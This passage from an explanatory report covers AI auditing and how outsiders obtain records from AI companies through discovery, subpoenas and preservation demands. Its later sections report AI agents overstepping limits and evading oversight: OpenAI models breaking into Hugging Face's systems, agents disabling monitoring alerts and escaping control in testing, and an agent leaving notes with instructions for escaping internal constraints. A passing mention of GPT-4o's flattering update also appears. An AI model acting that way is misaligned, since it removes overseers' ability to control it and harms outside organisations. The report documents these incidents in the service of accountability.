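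Most of the audits the researchers found showed no bias by a rule of thumb that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses. This is weak evidence about hiring tools in general, because so few audits were published and an employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to publish it.

Official enforcement did little to fill the gap. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection on its enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, the department had found one case of non-compliance and the Comptroller's team found 17 potential cases. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller calling enforcement "ineffective" and lists inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints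 among the reasons.

The 17 potential violations are unproven. But the gap between 17 and one is too large for a few borderline judgements to explain, and it suggests that a clean result from the department was very weak evidence of compliance. The department has since committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

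### Who audits the frontier developers

The companies that build the most capable models have largely chosen their own outside reviewers. Brundage and colleagues find that access to non-public information usually depends on individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used non-public evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, but the companies approved what it could publish from that evidence.

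The US government has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works through voluntary agreements and concentrates on national security. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that the center describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, not as an independent evaluator.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

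- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks the controls and sees that staff fix any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also aim to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

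These dates put the auditor's appointment a month before the minimum standards, so some auditors may start without a settled standard to compare against. They could help write one, but a firm that assesses controls it designed is reviewing its own work, a conflict Desai warns about. And if each company sets its own internal standards, six favourable reports might not be comparable.

Desai mainly complains that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them. The complaint is still fair, because a company could satisfy the pledge by hiring almost anyone.

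### Independence, payment and access

Anthropic has promised more access than the accord requires. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators such as METR to verify its safety commitments and report incidents. They would have access like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether this approach will create meaningful oversight.

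SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR will not be a meaningful check, for three reasons. METR has too few staff. It has disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic can also revoke any authority it grants METR.

The last objection is the hardest to answer. METR could recruit more people and keep anyone with a conflict off the project, but it can't give itself a bank supervisor's legal powers. If Anthropic refused to hand over a record, METR could complain publicly, as far as its contract allowed, or quit the project.

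Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have also been criticized for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Evaluators might be too lenient if they have friends at a laboratory, or too harsh if they were already alarmed when they arrived. Most people with the right expertise probably have some such connection, so rules for managing conflicts of interest are more realistic than searching for reviewers who have none.

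Brundage and colleagues propose several rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable reviewer. Anyone moving between the industry and an audit role would have to wait before starting. The paper also calls for a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of US listed companies, and for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company under audit. An auditor who depends on one of six possible clients for next year's income has a reason to soften this year's report, even if everyone involved is honest. Some of the paper's authors work for METR and other organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in how this market develops.

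### Whether good records mean a safe system

An auditor could find every document in order at a company whose model is unsafe. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI concluded that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. An auditor tracing those changes one at a time might have found a sensible reason and a good test result for each. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could turn into box-ticking.

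Testing a model without examining the records also has limits. A test result applies to the version tested, and auditors need a configuration history to establish that customers had that version. Tests of a public model also can't show how a company uses unreleased models internally or who can overrule its safety staff. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that research models had compromised other organisations' systems, Holz observed in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered or verified what had happened. Methods for auditing records may also stay useful for longer. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. But an auditor can trace an unapproved prompt in much the same way however capable the model is.

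Records are more useful for refuting a safety claim than for confirming one. Suppose a company claims that a filter screened every reply. If the configuration history shows that the filter was off for a week, the auditor can reject the claim without testing the model. If the history shows that the filter was on throughout, the auditor knows that the company did what it promised, but someone still has to test the filter to find out whether it caught much.

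Even a finding that a company kept its promise depends on how much the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and judge the third and fourth infeasible for now. At the first level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth.

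## Getting records from a company that withholds them

An outside auditor sees what the company has agreed to disclose. A person harmed by an AI system, or a regulator who suspects a breach of the law, rarely has such an agreement and may have to compel the company to hand over its records. The law offers several ways to do this, and each requires the outsider to show first that certain conditions are met.

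### What an outsider must show first

| Route | Who can use it | What they must show first | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US discovery | The parties to a lawsuit | A plausible claim, then that the records are relevant and proportionate | It can take years and cost millions |
| US regulator's subpoena | For example, a state attorney general | That the inquiry is within the regulator's powers and the records are reasonably relevant | Private claimants may never see the results |
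| Request under the EU AI Act | National authorities that supervise high-risk systems | Reasons for the request | Source code only if documents and tests have proved insufficient |
| Article 9 of the EU Product Liability Directive | People suing over a defective product | Facts and evidence that make the claim plausible | Not for purely financial loss |
| Data access request under EU law | Anyone whose personal data the company holds | Who they are | Covers only their own data |

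A US claimant has to state enough facts to make the claim plausible before seeing any of the company's records. Screenshots, leaks and the company's own publications often supply those facts. After that, the claimant can request documents, send written questions, inspect computers and question witnesses under oath. The company must prepare a witness to speak for it on topics the claimant lists. When judges decide whether a request is proportionate, they consider how easily each side can get the information, which helps an outsider suing a company that holds nearly all of it.

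The claimant can also subpoena organisations outside the lawsuit. If the mortgage customer sued the bank in a US court, they could subpoena the model's provider to find out which base model had answered on 10 March.

A regulator can demand records without first filing a lawsuit or proving that anyone broke the law. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may demand records if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

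Many European countries have nothing as broad as US discovery, but Article 9 of the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) helps people suing over defective products, including software, to obtain evidence. If the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the directive's preamble, this evidence includes documents that the defendant has to create by compiling what it already holds, so handing over raw log files may not be enough. Defendants can also request evidence from claimants.

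Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and the new rules cover only products that reach the market after that date. They apply to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. The mortgage customer's loss is financial, so Article 9 would not help even if the assistant were new enough to be covered. A data access request would be free and should produce the conversation of 10 March within about a month, if the bank still has it, but it would not produce the approvals or the release history.

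### Grounds for refusal and the usual answers

Many of the rulings on AI logs so far come from one group of lawsuits. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Other publishers and authors also sued, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles the cases together. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rules on disputes over evidence, and either side can ask District Judge Sidney Stein to overturn her rulings. The publishers want OpenAI's logs to see how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to users.

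According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, OpenAI objected that "99.99%" of a sample of 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the publishers' claims, and Judge Wang rejected that description. Even taken literally, the figure leaves 2,000 relevant conversations. The publishers also needed the rest, because OpenAI's defence relied partly on ChatGPT having substantial uses that do not infringe copyright, which made the harmless conversations relevant too. A party seeking records usually answers an objection about relevance by naming the disputed issue that each set of records would help to decide.

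OpenAI made a similar request for the Times' logs of its own use of AI tools, but the court refused. The logs had over 80,000 entries, and reviewing them would have taken an estimated 1,300 hours, or about a minute each. That is far fewer than 20 million conversations, so size alone doesn't explain the different results. What ChatGPT reproduces is central to the lawsuit, while the newspaper's own use of AI is closer to a side issue, and even a modest burden can outweigh evidence of little value. OpenAI sees it differently, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* accuses the newspaper of secretly deleting evidence that it used OpenAI's models extensively.

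When a company objects that a request is too burdensome, the outsider should ask for a sworn estimate and calculate how much work it implies. In August 2025 an OpenAI engineer, Vincent Monaco, estimated that removing personal details from 20 million conversations would take one engineer three to four weeks at a fifth of their time. That is three or four days of work, plus computing costs. If the estimate is reasonable, the outsider can narrow the request to certain dates, a few employees' files or a sample. Large requests made late tend to fail. MLex's *US judge rejects Sony's request to expand AI copyright case against Udio* (2026) reports that Sony Music asked to add 30,442 works to the 333 in its lawsuit against an AI music company near the end of document discovery. The judge refused, partly because of the extra production and review.

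User privacy is a more serious objection, because the people in the logs are not part of the lawsuit and never agreed to disclosure. The usual answer is to remove identifying details and have the court restrict who may see the rest. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Judge Wang relied on both safeguards and found that OpenAI had not shown how its users' privacy was still at risk. But removing names does not always make a conversation anonymous, since the details of someone's divorce, for example, may identify them. According to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025), it is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed identifying details.

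OpenAI offered to run search terms itself and hand over only the matches. This would have exposed far fewer people, but it would have let the company with the most to lose run the search, and search terms can miss paraphrases. The court did not require the publishers to accept the offer.

Trade secrets rarely justify a complete refusal. A court can limit access to the other side's lawyers and experts, or require them to inspect the material on a computer the company controls. A company can also label too much material confidential. In Sony's case against the music company Udio, a judge lifted an order that had sealed data Udio described as confidential, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge vacates order that sealed Udio's 'confidential' data*. By then, Udio had admitted in its formal answer to the lawsuit that it obtained training audio from YouTube.

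Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into an engineering discussion doesn't make the discussion privileged. The outsider should ask for a privilege log, which lists each withheld document's date, author, recipients and subject, and the reason for withholding it. A judge can then read the disputed documents in private.

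The main privilege dispute in the OpenAI case concerns datasets that OpenAI had deleted, which contained pirated books from the website Library Genesis. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Judge Wang ordered the company to hand over most of the requested staff messages and emails, because they were not legal advice. The judge later ordered OpenAI to disclose its messages with lawyers about the deletion too. OpenAI had first said that it deleted the datasets because it wasn't using them, then claimed that its reasons were privileged.

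Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* describes a hearing of nearly three hours at which OpenAI asked Judge Stein to overturn that order. The messages could cost OpenAI billions of dollars in damages if they show that it knowingly broke copyright law. Machine Herald's *Federal Court Orders OpenAI to Produce Over 100 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2026), an AI-written article and so a weak source, reports that the court has since required OpenAI to disclose documents about the deleted books. A company that offers an innocent explanation for a deletion risks having a judge let the other side test that explanation.

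Finally, a company may claim that a search is technically impossible when it would only be slow or expensive, or when nobody has written the software. Under US federal rules, a company need not at first produce electronic records that are too burdensome or costly to reach. But it must prove the burden or cost, and a judge can still order production for good cause. A good response is to ask which searches the company has already run for its own purposes, then question an engineer under oath. In the OpenAI case, the publishers took two years to reach that stage.

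### The dispute over OpenAI's logs

The publishers asked for OpenAI's training data in February 2024. At a hearing that September, OpenAI told the court it lacked tools to search the data efficiently. Instead, it offered a "sandbox", which consisted of laptops in a single room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could run their own searches. In a later motion for sanctions, the publishers complain of nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

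In November 2024 the publishers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased all of the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI replied that the publishers had asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive they should not have been using for storage. It said that no data was lost and that the publishers could run the searches again. On either account, the publishers lost usable work on a machine that OpenAI controlled. Anyone who accepts an inspection on the company's computers should agree beforehand on backups and on who may change the machines.

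Meanwhile, OpenAI was still deleting conversations. It said in January 2025 that it could not keep only those that mentioned the publishers' articles. On 13 May, Judge Wang ordered it to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on. The order covered conversations that users had chosen to delete, and OpenAI objected strongly on privacy grounds. Judge Stein left the order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he accepted the inference that some users might delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

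In October 2025 the court narrowed the order. From 26 September, OpenAI no longer had to keep newly deleted conversations, except those from accounts the publishers had flagged. It still had to keep what it had already saved.

The two sides also argued about how many logs OpenAI should produce. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample, and on 7 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to do so. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 but left out temporary chats, deleted chats and business accounts.

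OpenAI (2025) argued in its appeal that disclosure on this scale could not be proportionate. Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose phone calls the government had secretly recorded, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI. He also noted that OpenAI had found no case that required a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

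OpenAI delivered a first version of the conversation data in December, after using an AI tool that made 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang said that was more than a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January.

By then the publishers had learned of other collections of logs. A list of search terms that OpenAI sent them in June 2024 included the code name "Giraffe". They later established that Project Giraffe had studied how ChatGPT reproduced its training material, and that OpenAI had gathered 78 million conversations with identifying details removed, and another 10 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. These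 logs are valuable because they show what the system did without that filter. Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal, but postponed ruling on an earlier request for sanctions.

The publishers filed their full sanctions motion on 9 July 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* quotes law professor Robin Feldman, who called such a filing unusual. The motion makes two main allegations.

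The first is that OpenAI hid its ability to search. In May 2025 Monaco swore that the company's infrastructure had no mechanism for searching a large dataset of output logs for specific content, and that building one would be costly. Judge Wang later ordered him to testify again because he had been poorly prepared the first time and OpenAI's lawyers had obstructed the questioning. According to the publishers, he admitted in April 2026 that OpenAI had already built tools to search its training data and its logs for their articles. Much of his testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion, so outsiders can't check the publishers' account.

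If OpenAI could search the 78 million conversations for the publishers' articles in May 2025, the sworn statement was at least misleading, because 78 million conversations is a large dataset. OpenAI's earlier statements might still be defensible on a narrow reading. Searching tens of billions of compressed conversations is a different job from searching 78 million that engineers have already prepared, and OpenAI told the court that the Giraffe work had tried to answer a different question. But OpenAI said in May 2026 that the 78 million logs had been available on the inspection machine for over a year, which is hard to reconcile with its long campaign against producing them.

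The second allegation is that OpenAI deleted logs it had a duty to keep. The publishers say that it destroyed billions of conversations and almost all the logs from its developer interface, and compressed tens of billions more. Unlike the deleted logs, the compressed ones can be recovered, but someone has to pay for the work, and the question is who.

The publishers also say that OpenAI replaced a tenth of the 20 million sampled conversations with others. They attribute "over a million" of the replacements to deletions and 731,402 to a processing error. Together these make up about 9 per cent of the sample, unless "over a million" means nearly 1.3 million. The replacements matter most if the lost conversations differed from the rest, and Judge Stein's inference about why people delete things suggests that they might have differed. The date of a deletion also matters, because one between May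 and September 2025 could breach the preservation order directly, while for a later one the publishers might have to rely on OpenAI's general duty to keep evidence for a lawsuit.

They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat it as established that the logs would have shown substantial copying. Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". OpenAI formally replied in mid-August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that the company described the motion as an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the production. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI considered the disputed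 conduct routine in heavily litigated cases. Its own chronology of the lawsuit, which runs to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on the motion.

Until there is one, the judge's remarks are the safest guide. She has called the redacted logs unusable and found that OpenAI obstructed Monaco's first deposition. In February 2026 she described compliance with her preservation order as an "ongoing issue". She has not found that OpenAI lied about its search tools.

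### Designing the sample

The argument over replacements might have been smaller if an independent expert had set the rules for the sample. Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026) reports that Sony and Udio took this approach, jointly hiring a neutral statistician to help them reach a representative sample of the prompts that users typed into Udio's music generator and of its outputs. On 1 December 2026 Judge Jeannette Vargas ordered Udio to produce the sample by 18 December. The order does not give the sample's size. The approach isn't quick, as the order was the second extension for the sample alone, after ten other extensions in the case.

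If one conversation in 10,000 contains copied text, the share implied by OpenAI's "99.99%", then the expected number of matches in a random sample of *n* conversations is *n*/10,000. The actual number will usually differ from this by no more than about twice the square root of *n*/10,000.

| Conversations in the sample | Expected matches | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 4 to 16 |
| 1 million | 100 | 80 to 120 |
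| 20 million | 2,000 | 1,910 to 2,090 |

One million conversations would be enough for a fair estimate of the overall rate. But the 100 matches in that sample, divided among the 17 media organisations that joined the sanctions motion, would average about six each. With 20 million conversations, the average would be about 118. A claimant who needs only the overall rate can therefore accept a much smaller sample than one who has to prove that particular works were copied.

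If some logs were never eligible for selection, a larger sample cannot correct for their absence. Before anyone sees the data, the two sides should agree on which logs to sample from, how to treat deleted and temporary conversations, and what to do if a selected log is missing. The safest rule is to record each missing log and why it is missing, and draw any replacement at random.

### Alabama's subpoena as a model request

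After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Alabama's attorney general began an investigation under the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum*, dated 20 August, gave OpenAI until 14 September to answer 16 requests. Several of its terms are worth copying:

- **Every version.** Any copy that differs from another, even by a handwritten note, counts as a separate document. OpenAI must produce earlier versions even if they had different titles.
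- **An account of what is missing.** For each document it no longer has, OpenAI must give the author, recipients, date, title and contents, and explain where it went. If someone destroyed it, OpenAI must say who did so, when, how and why.
- **Staff concerns.** OpenAI must identify everyone who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and produce the related documents.
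- **A privilege log.** OpenAI must describe each document that it withholds or redacts on legal grounds, and must not destroy it.
- **Data about each file.** This includes when someone created and last changed it, who last saved it, and where it was stored.
- **A sworn statement.** The person who supervised the search must swear that the response is complete and that nobody has concealed or altered anything.

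The subpoena also defines the incident partly by citing a company blog post "as of August 6, 2026", so later edits to the post can't change what the request covers.

The request for staff concerns could produce the most useful evidence, but it also makes the employer compile a list of the people who complained. Investigators worried about retaliation could invite staff to contact them directly.

Other parts of the subpoena need work before anyone reuses them. It requests "all Documents relating to" the incident with no date limits, which invites an objection that the request is too burdensome. It requires an MD5 hash for each file, which is adequate for spotting duplicates, but SHA-256 would be better because people can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash. It also has no separate request for a guide to the log fields. The publishers needed one, and OpenAI told them that it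 had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs. If no guide exists, the next step is to question an engineer who uses the logs.

For the mortgage assistant, a narrower request could ask for every version of the system prompt that the bank wrote or used between 1 February and 10 March, including drafts, along with each version's change record, approval and release history. It could also ask for any message in which an employee questioned version 14. The bank would find it hard to object that this request is vague or excessive.

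### What California took from OpenAI's records

California had opened a formal investigation of the same incident in August. It served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), and sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations.

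Most of the evidence about OpenAI's internal affairs that has been reported from the complaint comes from what the company told the state or published. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted report, says that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. The state's press release puts the figure at "at least 80". Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) adds that the state cites an OpenAI report from early October, which says that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also uses OpenAI's statement that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

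Such admissions are strong evidence because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own failures. They are also selective, since OpenAI decided what to count and publish. "Over 80 times" could mean 80 serious escapes or a few serious ones among many trivial ones, and only the incident records would show which. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. He said the lawsuit singled OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

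The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* goes further than the admissions. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and claims that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. Like Florida in its own complaint, California pleads these facts "on information and belief". To prove that OpenAI ignored the signs rather than missed them, California would need alerts that someone at OpenAI opened and evidence of what that person did next.

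## When records have been lost or never kept

California can prove that OpenAI ignored its monitoring alerts only if the alerts still exist. Records often disappear for ordinary reasons before anyone asks for them, and some systems never create them. An investigator who finds a gap has to establish the cause, because a missing log only sometimes suggests guilt.

### How records disappear

| Cause | How it happens | What to ask for |
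|---|---|---|
| Routine deletion | A scheduled job removes logs after a set number of days | The schedule, the job's own log, and whether other records of the same age have gone too |
| Privacy deletion | A user deletes a chat, or the company carries out a legal request to erase data | The dated request, and any entry that survives without its contents |
| Overwriting | An engineer saves a new prompt over the old one, or a device reuses its storage | Backups, earlier saved versions, and a forensic copy of the device |
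| Disappearing messages | A chat app erases messages on a timer | Who chose the timer and when, and the recipients' phones |
| Staff departures | IT staff wipe a leaver's laptop and close the account | The date of departure and the policy on wiping |
| Sale or bankruptcy | A buyer takes the product but not the old records, or nobody pays for storage | The list of data in the sale contract |
| Deliberate destruction | Someone deletes particular files because of what they contain | Administrator logs, and whether similar but harmless files survive |
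| No record made | The designers left it out | Design documents that discuss the choice |

Routine deletion can become misconduct if a company lets it continue during a lawsuit. *WeRide Corp. et al v. Huang et al* (2020), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, concerned AllRide, a self-driving start-up that a rival had sued over trade secrets. AllRide left automatic deletion running on its email server, wiped former employees' computers, and began using a chat app with disappearing messages. The judge imposed the most severe penalty available, so AllRide lost without a trial.

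OpenAI made a similar accusation in February 2026 against xAI, which is suing OpenAI and Apple over App Store rankings. According to AppleInsider, OpenAI said that xAI's staff used "message-destruction tools" and that xAI had not produced a single useful non-public document. OpenAI asked the court to ban the tools and appoint a neutral forensic inspector. This is one litigant's claim about another, and news publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs. Phones and app settings would show whether xAI's staff used auto-delete timers, but the messages may survive only if a recipient kept a copy.

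A sale can also separate records from the people who need them. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, went bankrupt in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of minors who had used it. In December it announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction and would receive its user data, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. This exclusion protects children's privacy, but it also means that claimants in cases about minors should find out who will hold those conversations after the sale and ask the bankruptcy court to have them kept.

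### A police tool that kept no first draft

Draft One, a product from the police equipment company Axon, uses a language model to write a police report from the audio of an officer's body camera. The officer then edits and submits the report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found in July 2025 that the product did not keep the model's first draft after the officer copied the text into another records system and closed the window.

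Axon designed the tool not to keep drafts. In a recorded discussion that the foundation quoted, an Axon product manager said the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors, who may have to hand drafts to the defence. He also presented the lack of extra copies as an advantage. A defender of the design could argue that police forces did not usually keep officers' rough drafts before AI, and that the officer still signs the final report.

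Unlike a language model, an officer who wrote a rough draft can answer questions about it in court. If a report states that a suspect "lunged", the camera recording may show that the word is wrong, but without the model's draft nobody can tell whether the model or the officer introduced it. An officer could blame the software for a false statement, and a department could not measure how often its staff correct the software's mistakes. Running the same audio through the software, Draft One, later would not show where the word came from, because the model may have changed and may word the same events differently each time.

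California responded with SB 524, which took effect in January 2026. It requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it drew on. Each report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed it. The law therefore requires agencies to keep a record that Axon regarded as a burden. It applies only to police reports in California.

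### When the duty to preserve begins

In the US, a company must preserve evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit or an investigation, which is often well before anyone sues. A letter threatening a claim is the clearest trigger, but a death or a serious security breach can be enough on its own. Companies sometimes establish the date themselves by withholding documents on the ground that they were written in anticipation of a lawsuit. A company that withholds a May memo on this ground will struggle to claim that it expected no lawsuit until August.

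Suppose the mortgage customer writes to the bank in June and threatens to sue over the advice of 10 March. If the bank keeps its logs for only six months, it has until September to stop the scheduled deletion of that conversation. Someone has to change the settings of the deletion job and check that the change worked. An email telling staff to keep relevant documents isn't enough, because the logs are deleted automatically.

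A legal hold on an AI system should cover more than logs and email:

- **The model.** The bank should keep its fine-tuned version 6 and ask its provider, in writing, to keep the base model. Providers retire old models, and an investigator can't replay a conversation on a model that no longer exists.
- **Prompts and settings.** The hold should cover versions 13 and 14 of the system prompt, with drafts, sampling settings, feature flags and the advice filter with its threshold.
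- **Data that the system consulted.** Here that means the product catalogue and the eligibility rules as they stood on 10 March.
- **Whatever is needed to run it.** A saved model is of little use without the code and the tools it called.
- **Tests and training material.** These include results from before release, raters' feedback and the data used for fine-tuning.
- **People's messages and devices.** Staff should turn off disappearing messages, and IT should stop wiping leavers' laptops.

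A model with 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so a copy fits on an ordinary portable drive. Prompts and data are harder to preserve because engineers update them every week and may overwrite the old versions before a lawyer knows they exist.

Fifteen state attorneys general sent OpenAI a preservation demand on 3 August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), lists 11 categories of material and warns that failure to act at once could lead to spoliation sanctions. Besides the intrusion and OpenAI's discovery of it, the categories include:

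- the unreleased model that took part
- earlier cases in which OpenAI's models or agents had entered computer systems without permission
- notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself, with instructions for escaping the company's internal constraints, and what OpenAI did about them
- complaints and recommendations about safeguards for testing
- material relating to staff who took part in these events or knew of them

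The letter lists the model itself among the things to preserve, which would be unnecessary in a demand to an ordinary company. It also covers evidence that OpenAI's own agents produced, which an automated clean-up could easily delete as temporary files. The states relied on press reports about those notes, so preservation would also let them check whether the reports were accurate.

The demand is less precise about technical matters. Each category begins "All materials relating in any way to", and none mentions system prompts, monitoring settings or the configuration of the test environment. A lawyer would read the phrase as covering all of these, but an engineer suspending a deletion job needs a list of systems. OpenAI's duty to preserve records probably began before the letter arrived, when it learned in July that its models were responsible for a break-in already reported to the FBI. The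 letter makes it very hard for the company to deny expecting legal action from August onwards. Alabama, one of the 15, issued its subpoena 17 days later.

### Tesla's missing crash data

A fatal Autopilot crash led to a long dispute over data that Tesla said it did not have. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo at about 62 miles an hour when he bent down to look for his phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. A Florida jury later assigned Tesla a third of the blame.

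After the crash, the car bundled its camera video and sensor data into a file that Tesla calls a snapshot and uploaded it to the company's servers. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, report that a server confirmed receipt and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion. Teslas did this as standard, and the data stay on the chip until something overwrites them. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which draws on the trial transcripts, reports that the file reached Tesla's servers at 6.16 p.m. Pacific time (9.16 p.m. in Florida), two minutes after the crash.

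The police tried to get the data first. Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol testified that in May 2019 a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and told him what to write in a letter instead. Tesla responded with call logs and an owner's manual, but not the snapshot. In June Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the computer that held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data that day.

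The most reliable account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021, and from May 2023 the plaintiffs asked for the crash data and a video that Tesla could make from it. Tesla searched its index using the identifiers for the car's Autopilot computer and the trip. It found camera footage and some logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In May 2024 it told the court that it had no log data beyond what it had already produced.

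That August the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected strongly because starting the computer could trigger updates that overwrote the deleted file. He worked from a forensic copy instead, and in October he found the snapshot data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then accepted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. Electrek dates this admission to May 2025, but it already appears in the court's order of 14 April.

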